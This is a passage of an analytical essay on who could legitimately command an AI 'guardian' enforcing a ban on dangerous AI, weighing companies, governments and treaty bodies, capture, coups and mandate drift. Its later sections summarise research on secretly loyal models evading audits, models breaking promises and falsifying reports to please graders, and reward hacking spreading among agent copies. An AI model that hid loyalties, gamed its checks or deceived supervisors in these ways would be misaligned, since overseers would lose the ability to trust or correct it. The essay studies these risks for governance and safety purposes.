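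A company's failure to persuade governments is also evidence that the company may be wrong, although the governments may instead be slow or foolish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies could each launch a guardian, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the time has come, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The danger grows with the number of potential guardians, just as it does with the number of AI projects. As with shared command, requiring several independent parties to agree would reduce this risk but slow the decision.

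### A standard for global institutions

Anyone who rejects rule by a single company still needs a standard for judging the alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose one for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. It concerns whether an institution has the right to rule, not whether people accept it as legitimate. If an institution meets the standard, the people under its rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

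They set the bar below full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and may need an institution before they can settle it. They ask whether an institution meets three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of changing over.
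- **Integrity.** Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, under which Iraq could sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government.

Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They do not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. And they require that outsiders be able to get the information they need to challenge how the institution works, whom it answers to and even what it is for. An institution that hides this information gives outsiders reason to suspect that something is wrong with it.

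A guardian's decisions would be especially hard to contest. The guardian would have good reasons to keep secret its detection methods and the dangerous designs it had found. Buchanan and Keohane also rely on officials being unsure what their critics know. Information about an institution is scattered among many independent groups, and officials behave better because they cannot predict when someone will put it together. A guardian that monitored everyone's computers might know exactly what its critics knew. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out conditions that a superintelligent authority would have to meet, including accountability and non-domination. Rost concludes that theories of governance have always assumed, and depend on, rulers and ruled having comparable intelligence. Critics who could not follow a far more intelligent guardian's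 reasoning could hardly contest its decisions.

Supporters of a guardian might appeal to an exception. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their substantive criteria if there is no feasible alternative and having no institution would be "sufficiently grim". Human extinction would certainly meet that description. But they also require reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the will to correct the fault. A guardian that other people could still correct might meet this condition, but one whose builders had permanently fixed its goals could not if the fault lay in those goals.

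The standard is also lenient for a guardian, because Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that generally do not use force themselves and that need states' consent for major actions. A guardian would claim much more power, so meeting the standard is probably the least anyone should ask of it.

### Would a kind ruler still be a master?

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, in which people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. Pettit calls this domination. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. Laws do not dominate the people who live under them if those people have enough control over how the government uses its power.

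In 2023 Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI and argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning and then disputes his conclusion. Citizens of a free state can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, even one that asked people what they wanted and listened to the answers. People would depend on its goodwill as pets depend on a kind owner's.

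Morgan Luck replies that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could remove him. Luck thinks many people would reject that conclusion. He suggests that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons. In his main example, a decadent future humanity decides to attack alien civilisations. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attack, while an AI that could overrule us would prevent it. Luck prefers the second AI even though it dominates us.

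The example shows convincingly that it can be right to stop people against their will, but not that the power to do so must be unchecked. The aliens have a stake too, and an enforcer that answered to them as well as to humans could stop the attack without being anyone's master. Similarly, everyone endangered by a reckless laboratory could share control of whatever enforces a ban on dangerous AI. The comparison with God also leaves out the main difficulty, which is finding out whether a guardian is good. God in Luck's argument is good by definition, but people might learn whether a guardian was good only after losing the power to do anything about it. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

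The republican view also counts against leaving AI projects alone, because anyone who can build a lethal AI has unchecked power over everyone it might kill. Pettit wants a state strong enough to protect people from private domination and constrained enough not to dominate them itself. He wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain such a state.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney addresses much the same problem between states. He argues that people are insecure both when no authority restrains the powerful and when one authority has all the power. His remedy is a constitution under which the parts of the system restrain each other. Before the Civil War, for example, the American states gave up war against one another but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army, so neither level could easily crush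 the other. The arrangement lasted about seventy years before it broke down over slavery.

For a guardian, limits of this kind might mean that one body looks for forbidden projects, a separate one authorises force, and a third can cut the power to the guardian's chips. Each division would add delay, and the limits would do little to restrain the guardian unless the people enforcing them could still win a confrontation with it.

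### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Plato thought that the wise should rule because they know best what is good. Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and criticised it at length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He agreed that experts often know more than other people, and that a sensible person consults a doctor. But the patient can still refuse an operation or find another doctor, and guardianship would take that final decision away.

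Dahl also argued that ruling well requires moral understanding, technical knowledge and the determination to act for the common good, and that expertise in one field does not guarantee any of the rest. In an earlier book on nuclear weapons, he warned that a few officials and specialists were making largely moral choices for everyone, such as which risks to run. A guardian would have to make similar choices. Suppose permitting a type of AI would save a million lives through better medicine but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Greater intelligence could make both estimates more accurate, but it would not by itself settle whether the lives are worth the risk.

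A superintelligence might understand both morality and medicine better than people do. If so, Dahl's doubts about human experts would apply less strongly to it. But people would still need some reason to believe that it understood morality better. If they could check the guardian's moral judgements, they could also help make them. Otherwise, they would have to trust that it was wise.

A permanent guardian would keep adults in the position of children. Parents rightly have authority over their children, but they answer to courts, and their authority ends when the child grows up. Luck mentions the argument that a superintelligence's authority over people might be justified in the same way as parents' authority, but does not endorse it.

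Dahl proposed assemblies of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study one issue with expert help for a year or so and then announce their choices. A standing assembly of this kind, drawn from many countries, could judge whether an AI emergency existed before anyone used force. Its members would know less about AI than a company's researchers, but they would not profit from the answer. They would have to meet in advance, because an emergency might not leave them a year to study the issue.

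### Three possible holders

These standards give quite different results for a company that acts alone, an elected government that answers only to its own voters, and a treaty body.

| Test | Company | Elected government | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects basic rights | Possible, but voluntary | Likely at home, less certain abroad | Possible if the treaty requires it |
| Better than feasible alternatives | Only if no public body could act in time | Only if no joint body could act in time | Yes, if it can act fast enough |
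| True to its own purposes | Doubtful while it competes with the projects it bans | Doubtful if it exempts its own companies | Depends on whether powerful members obey the rules |
| Has consent and is open to contestation | Fails | Passes at home, fails abroad | Can pass |
| Avoids domination | Fails | Fails for foreigners | Passes only if members can stop the guardian |
| Rests on more than superior knowledge | Fails | Passes at home, fails abroad | Passes where governments speak for their people |

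The company has the weakest claim to this power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how one could end up ruling the world without having planned to. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, that board could become a de facto world government, even though shareholders or founders had chosen its members for quite different work.

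People in the industry saw this danger as early as 2017, when Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI sent Elon Musk an email warning against creating a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, quotes the email. Brockman and Sutskever objected to the power itself, whatever Musk intended to do with it, which is very close to Pettit's view. A company would have a better claim to this power if it gave outsiders a veto over its board, but the more control it gave away, the less it would be acting alone.

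An elected government has a claim to act for its own citizens, who can criticise it and vote it out, but not for anyone else. The United States, for example, has about 4 percent of the world's people, so an American guardian would rule the other 96 percent without their votes. Buchanan and Keohane consider it a deep flaw of democracies in general that they answer only to their own people, even when their decisions seriously affect others. A government may still stop a foreign project that threatens to kill its citizens, but this right to defend them would not entitle it to decide what AI the rest of the world may use.

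A body created by treaty could pass every test, but many such bodies would not. Under MIRI's draft treaty, most governments would at first have no vote on the main decisions and no practical way to leave. Since a ban on dangerous AI cannot let states opt out, they would have to consent collectively. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution. The guardian's powers could therefore lapse unless, say, two-thirds of members renewed them every five years. Weak states might feel unable to refuse, as Buchanan and Keohane say of membership in the World Trade Organization, so a secret ballot might help.

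The treaty body has the best claim to rule when many governments can question and block its decisions, but those same powers could prevent it from acting in time. If it regularly failed to stop dangerous projects, it would no longer pass the test of comparative benefit. If its members built a guardian that they could no longer switch off, the guardian would dominate all of them, even if they had voted fairly to create it.

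### Time limits and later consent

The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies. A consul named the dictator, normally at the Senate's request, for at most six months. The dictator did not decide whether there was an emergency and could not extend his own term. The limit generally held for about three centuries. Then Sulla, who had just won a civil war, took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Each man already had an army that nobody in Rome could defeat.

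A time limit helps if somebody else can enforce it. A company that seized power for a year would still fail the tests of consent and domination, but it would do less wrong than one that seized power permanently. The limit must also be short enough to matter to the people living under it. Goertzel's Nanny would rule for 200 years, so nobody alive at the start would expect to see it end.

People might also approve of a guardian after it had saved them. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the president of France, sought this kind of approval in December 1851, after dissolving parliament by force and having his leading opponents arrested. About 92 percent of voters approved, and within a year he was emperor. The vote may have reflected genuine support, but voters had no safe way to organise against him and no reason to think he would leave if he lost.

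A vote would give a guardian more legitimacy if people could campaign against it freely, if somebody else counted the votes, and if losing would end its rule. The guardian would also have to stay out of the campaign, because an AI that could persuade almost anyone could win almost any vote. Approval under these conditions could authorise a guardian that had taken power without permission, at least until the next vote. It would authorise only its rule from then on, because the survivors cannot consent on behalf of the people the guardian killed while taking power.

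## Capture by the people who command the guardian

Capture means that a small group turns the guardian to its own ends. The group may already be lawfully in charge, or it may take control from those who are. This could happen under a company, an elected government, or even a treaty body that its members approved fairly. Any powerful state can be captured in a similar way, but capturing a guardian would probably take fewer people and be much harder to undo.

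### When nobody can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. They did not, and within hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. If he had sent obedient robots instead of soldiers, they might have removed the lawmakers before the vote.

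In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect AI to let a few people seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They identify three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as weapons design and hacking. A guardian under human command comes close to having the first and third risk factors by design, because it obeys a small number of people and nobody else is allowed to have comparable AI.

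Opponents of an ordinary dictatorship can also look abroad for help and refuge. After Chile's army seized power in 1973, exiles campaigned against it from Mexico, Italy and Sweden. A captured guardian that could reach people everywhere would leave its opponents no such refuge.

Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove some potential plotters, since soldiers have carried out many coups. But the danger would move to whoever can give the robots orders or change their software, and that may be a much smaller group than an officer corps.

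### How authoritarian rulers lose power

Most rulers who lost power irregularly lost it to people close to them. Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders for *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He could establish how 303 of them lost power after the Second World War in ways their constitutions did not provide for.

| What ended their rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A coup by members of the government, army or security services | 205 | 68% |
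| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table leaves out dictators who died naturally in office or left under their regime's own rules, so it does not show that most dictators fall to insiders. In a broader count of autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, only about a third fell to coups. Coups have also become rarer. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, quoted in The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014), found that coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in the most recent decade. Using Svolik's data, updated to 2012, the two report in Good Authority's *autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* that the share of autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War.

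Commanding a guardian would be worth far more than ruling any dictatorship, so insiders might try to seize it at much worse odds. If an insider loses 20 when a plot fails and gains 10 when it succeeds, the plot is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If success brings 100, any chance above one in six is enough. However, a guardian could also help its holder detect plots, and this might reduce the chance of success by more than the larger prize reduces the chance a plotter needs. We can't tell from the historical figures which effect would be larger. Amadori and colleagues also think it is unclear whether a state that won the AI race could stay internally stable.

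Fewer coups would not necessarily mean less capture. In Svolik's theory, a dictator's allies restrain him by threatening to remove him. If he gains enough power to survive such an attempt, they can no longer restrain him, and he can rule without them, often for decades. A guardian could immediately give that much power to the leader of the government that holds it. That government would look stable to outsiders even though one person had taken control of it.

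A small yearly risk of capture adds up over many years. At 1 percent a year, the chance that someone captures a guardian at least once in 200 years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 18 percent. Goertzel's Nanny would avoid much of this risk because nobody commands it after launch, but its builders could still give it goals that favour themselves.

### A government turns on its opponents

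A head of government could misuse a guardian without giving it any new powers. To find and stop hidden AI projects, the guardian already has to watch private computers, follow specialists and disable chips. The same powers could reveal an opposition party's plans and shut down its computers. The government could say that the party was hiding a forbidden project and that the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

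Officials have sometimes stopped this kind of abuse by not acting on a request. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and took no action. He later told Congress about the request. An AI system that simply followed orders would have started the investigations, and there might have been no official to tell Congress.

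A guardian would be particularly easy to misuse because each step would look like normal enforcement. Everybody can see that something is wrong when soldiers surround a parliament, but only people who have seen the evidence can judge whether a guardian had good reason to close a data centre. Courts could examine that evidence in secret, as some already do in espionage cases, but judges would depend on the guardian to explain most of it.

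### A company overpowers its own state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that a leading AI company could become more powerful than the government that is supposed to regulate it. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to repair software faster than other systems can attack it. As long as the top companies are only months apart, a government can use one company's system to check another's. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead in months will mean a much larger lead in capability. A system three months ahead would be about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

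The police and the army might then depend entirely on one company. Cotra writes that if the company's AI were loyal to its chief executive, the state would be in much the same position as one run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

The second version seems less likely to succeed. Weapons need factories and materials as well as designs. A government can also arrest executives or cut off a data centre's electricity while it still has forces it can trust. The first version is more worrying because the state would have given up those forces voluntarily. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks governments are more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies. That would protect the state from the company, but it would also give the head of government more influence over what the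 AI is trained to do.

Cotra suggests two remedies. One is to make companies sell any model they use internally, so that nobody else falls far behind. This would defeat the purpose of a guardian, but a guardian's builders could instead give several public bodies access to the same system, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend for powerful AI in general. The other remedy, training models to obey the law instead of the company, is easier to combine with a guardian. Cotra notes that both remedies would need a third party to verify that companies complied.

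### Hidden loyalties

Insiders might not need to seize command if they could influence how the guardian was trained. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Davidson and his co-authors add that such a model could pass on its loyalty if developers used it to build its successors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count insiders and foreign states among the main threats. They think current models cannot yet scheme persistently on someone's behalf, but that this could change soon.

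In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and behave normally otherwise, then tested whether auditors could find this secret loyalty. The models showed it in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that were not. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing, even when they knew what circumstances triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, they exposed it through direct questions in 7 to 17 percent of attempts.

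That low rate would still be useful, because an auditor can ask many times. At 10 percent per attempt, thirty independent attempts would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing the loyalty at least once. A guardian's auditors could test for each likely beneficiary, such as the head of government and the company's founders. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a larger amount of ordinary training data, naming the politician exposed the loyalty in at most 3 percent of attempts. Checking the training data worked better, and identified harmful examples even when they were rare, though with more false alarms. An auditor who cannot see the training data may therefore miss a loyalty that an auditor with full access would find.

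Better tools can help somewhat. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including loyalty to a particular country, and had an AI investigator examine them. The investigator, which could make ten guesses about each model, identified the behaviour in about 36 percent of its investigations using ordinary conversation and in 58 percent using the best tool. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The improvement largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then received stronger training not to confess. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better, but the people hiding a loyalty could use stronger models too.

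An AI may also favour its superiors without anyone planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models, mostly older ones, whether a fictional company should cut its investments. The cuts would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus but harm the company's future. The researchers told each model to be objective and changed only whom it reported to. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for models reporting to an outside auditor.

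This difference is weak evidence, because one at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, and three of the eight models showed no sign of favouring the chief executive. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, four models that reported to the chief executive raised their cuts by 12 points when the bonus went to their own superior, but by only 4 points when it went to another executive.

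Some AI systems already in use show signs of similar behaviour. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some play down controversies about their own makers. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 0.15 on its scale, where 0 means even-handed and 1 means always favouring the maker and criticising other companies. One deployed model, which the LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* identifies as xAI's, looked up a particular individual's views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. This behaviour would not bring down a government, but a guardian with a slight bias towards its holder could apply it to thousands of decisions about which projects to close.

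### Bending the rules against competitors

A group could also profit from a guardian without controlling it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, particularly rules that keep out competitors. Economists now call this regulatory capture. His examples included the agency that licensed American airlines, which had approved no new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them and where railways faced less competition from them, although better roads mattered too.

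Stigler's explanation is that a few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while its cost is spread over many people who barely notice it. Suppose that forbidding a cheap training method would raise three AI companies' profits by $1 billion each and cost 300 million customers $20 each. Together, the customers would lose $6 billion, twice what the companies gained. But each company could spend hundreds of millions on lobbying, while no customer would spend much time trying to save $20.

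A guardian that decides which AI research is dangerous would be an attractive target for capture. The best evidence about new methods would come from the leading companies, which could stress the risks of their competitors' approaches and play down their own. They could also support safety tests so expensive that only large companies could pay for them. Such tests might be justified, and the companies might sincerely believe in them, so it would be hard to tell capture from good advice.

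An AI guardian would prevent some kinds of capture, since companies couldn't influence it with the prospect of a well-paid job, as they can with human regulators. But companies could still mislead it by choosing which evidence to submit. A single guardian would also leave no other regulator's decisions to compare with its own. When one country's regulator wrongly bans a medicine, doctors can point to countries where patients take it safely. If the guardian wrongly banned a training method everywhere, no one would be able to show that the method was harmless.

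Regulatory capture can be reversed. In 1978 the US Congress began to open the airline market to new companies, despite objections from most of the large airlines. It could do this because it had more authority than the agency the airlines had captured. A guardian would need to leave some body with similar authority over its rules.

### Safeguards on command

No single safeguard covers all of these routes. The table compares five that people have proposed for AI or used for other dangerous technologies.

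| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it could fail | Does it slow enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided command | One body finding, judging and punishing violations alone | One person appoints the heads of every body | Yes, whenever a case passes between bodies |
| Several independent keys | One leader or thief giving orders alone | The keyholders collude, or someone can replace them | Yes, and reluctant keyholders could block action |
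| Published rules of conduct | Quiet changes to what the guardian may do | The holder secretly trains it on other rules | Very little |
| Outside audit | Hidden loyalties and unannounced versions | Auditors lack access or depend on the holder | Mainly when the system needs an update |
| Training to refuse unlawful orders | Obedience during an open seizure of power | The leader changes the law or retrains the system | Only when it wrongly refuses |

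Dividing a guardian's keys among several people protects against misuse by any one of them, but not by someone who controls them all. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, which prevents one of them from starting a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In the earlier example of shared command, requiring three of five independent approvals cut a 10 percent risk of abuse to about 0.9 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a head of government can replace or intimidate all the keyholders, the total risk rises to almost 6 percent. Requiring four of seven approvals lowers it only to about 5.3 percent. Choosing keyholders whom no one person can dismiss would help more.

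Published rules make it easier for employees and outsiders to recognise a breach. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published rules for its model Claude. Under these rules, a global takeover by any group that uses AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", is among the most catastrophic outcomes. A company that published one set of rules and trained its model on another would have to deceive its own staff as well as the public. However, the model has to judge which uses of power are illegitimate. President Yoon claimed to be using his constitutional powers, and an AI with only his account of events might have believed him.

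Outside audits are the main protection against hidden loyalties, but they are not yet reliable. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing models, checking training data, improving the security of computers used in training, and monitoring systems in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. For a guardian, auditors would need the training data, a way to confirm that the system in use is the one they examined, and a budget that the holder could not cut.

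*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that people acting for others must still obey the law. A guardian trained this way could refuse as Walters did, and every copy of it would do the same, but if the training failed, every copy might obey illegal orders.

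Researchers have only begun to test how well AI agents obey the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures whether they break European Union law while carrying out ordinary, harmless requests, but does not cover tasks with several steps. Someone planning a coup would probably divide it into many orders that each looked lawful.

A leader might also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI trained only to follow current law would have obeyed those laws. Builders could instead train the guardian on principles that no government can change. But a system that can refuse its commanders is harder to correct if its goals are wrong.

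A holder would need audits as well as keys and divided command, despite the delay. Keys and divided command would not stop a guardian with a hidden loyalty, which might act without waiting for an order, and audits would not stop a lawful leader from giving a faithful guardian bad orders. The holder could reduce the delay by requiring fewer approvals for reversible actions than for permanent ones. For example, one body might be allowed to pause a suspicious data centre for three days, while destroying its hardware or arresting its staff would require several keys. Someone who captured the guardian could still misuse the pauses, for instance to silence opponents just before an election, so an independent court would need the power to end them early.

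## Drift in the guardian's goals and mandate

A guardian could go wrong even if nobody seizes it, because its goals or mandate could drift, changing gradually without anyone properly deciding on the change. Goal drift happens in the AI itself. Its goals may differ slightly from the intended ones from the start, or they may shift as its operators retrain, copy and upgrade it. Mandate drift happens in the rules about what the guardian may do, and it can happen even if the AI's goals stay the same. For example, a ban on superintelligence could grow to cover chips, then research, then speech.

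### Would a guardian keep its goals?

Goertzel thinks the guardian, which he calls an AI Nanny, would keep its original goals. When critics asked why it wouldn't drop them and become a dictator, he replied that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, not a law about all intelligent systems. Unlike people, the Nanny would be built to pursue a fixed set of goals, so he sees no reason it would become greedy or selfish.

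The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any kind would seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies mainly to AIs that compete for survival with others of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone built one in secret. This answer seems inadequate, because more resources help with almost any ambitious goal even without competitors, and the Nanny's goals include staying more powerful than everyone else.

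Goertzel is right that a system which chooses its actions by its goals has a reason to protect those goals. But it would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly, so his reply leaves open whether the goals would be the right ones. He also assumes that builders can write the goals down explicitly, as in the AI designs he favours, and concedes that a Nanny might be harder to make from a system whose designers barely understood how it worked. Today's leading models are much closer to that kind of system, because developers shape them through training and cannot simply write a goal into them or reliably read one out.

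This leads to Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny needs most of the solutions a fully aligned AI would need. The builders would have to specify what they want, train a system that pursues it, and make sure it still does so in situations nobody foresaw. For example, to apply its inhibition against acts that a large majority would oppose, the Nanny has to predict the informed opinions of billions of people, which requires a good understanding of human values. Leaving out radical self-improvement removes one very hard problem, but the builders would still have to solve all of these.

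The objection is convincing against Goertzel's Nanny but weaker against a system that only looks for large training runs and leaves every decision about force to people. Such a system needs a much simpler goal, although it would also do much less of a guardian's work.

### What training can teach a model to want

Goertzel asks what force could change the Nanny's goals, and one such force is training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

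Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write different code. The researchers applied this method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages followed the grader's preference more. When the documents set users against company leaders instead, the balance between those two changed comparatively little from stage to stage.

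Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. This effect also grew in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

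These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Companies also give models safety training before release, which might reduce the effect. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways too, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models' behaviour before and after broadly enough to rule this out. They did check the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it mostly identified the right authority.

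The main worry for a guardian is how it would behave once grading stops or becomes unreliable. Nobody would grade a guardian without a holder after its launch, so a system that had behaved well only to earn high scores might then behave quite differently. A holder could keep scoring its guardian, but only on what people can observe. If the holder rewarded it for every month without a known violation, the guardian could earn the same score by overlooking hidden AI projects as by stopping them. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may not fix this, because training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly guesses what the grader wants. Watching the model more closely may not be enough either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

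### How bad habits spread among copies

A guardian would probably consist of many copies that read and build on each other's work. Such a group can misbehave even if a single copy rarely does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

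In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. In networks where the honest agents gave no warning, the share of other agents that cheated reached 30 percent within a few rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

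The comparison between neighbours could partly reflect other differences between them. Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of cause because they varied only what the agents saw. In one, agents read a record of teammates' work that contained zero, one or three cheats, each marked as accepted.

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
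| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked well only if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. In that case 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent after acceptance.

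None of this changed the models themselves, and the habit was often short-lived. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

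A guardian's copies might not start fresh, because they would need a shared record of past cases. Suppose one copy closes a laboratory on thin evidence and an automated check approves the decision. Other copies could treat that level of evidence as the normal standard of proof and close more laboratories on even less. An auditor who tested a single copy in isolation would find nothing wrong.

The study is an imperfect comparison for a guardian, because every task was a programming problem with a test that only a cheat could pass, and few enforcement decisions are like that. But a guardian that had to certify a whole country as free of hidden projects might be in a similar position, since nobody could honestly be certain. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted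 cheat. If a guardian's copies all came from a model that resistant, copying would be much less of a danger. But resistance in one kind of test may not extend to others, and AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it.

Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, so reversal helps but does not fully undo the damage. A guardian's operators could also keep some copies of the guardian away from the shared record and compare their decisions with those of the other copies. The isolated copies would be less useful for daily work because they could not learn from past cases.

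### A mandate that kept growing

A mandate can drift even when only humans control it, as happened with the American law that authorised military force after the 9/11 attacks. Grimmett (2006), in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, recounts that Congress passed the law on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. It let the president use force against those he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, and against anyone who had harboured them. Congress had rejected a broader White House draft that would have allowed force to prevent future terrorism in general. The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere* quotes Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, who thought the final text was broad enough for the president's needs but also "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits.

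The law named no country or organisation and had no expiry date. Officials came to read it as covering al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase it does not contain. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch but had since broken with al-Qaeda. By 2021 the government had invoked the law in 22 countries for combat, detention and support to foreign armies. The National Constitution Center lists strikes in Nigeria among the law's recent uses.

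Even 22 is far below the 85 countries in which the United States carried out what the government called counterterrorism operations between 2018 and 2020, according to Savell (2021) in *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*. Savell criticises the lack of transparency and oversight. Presidents have to report only operations in which American troops face hostilities or are about to.

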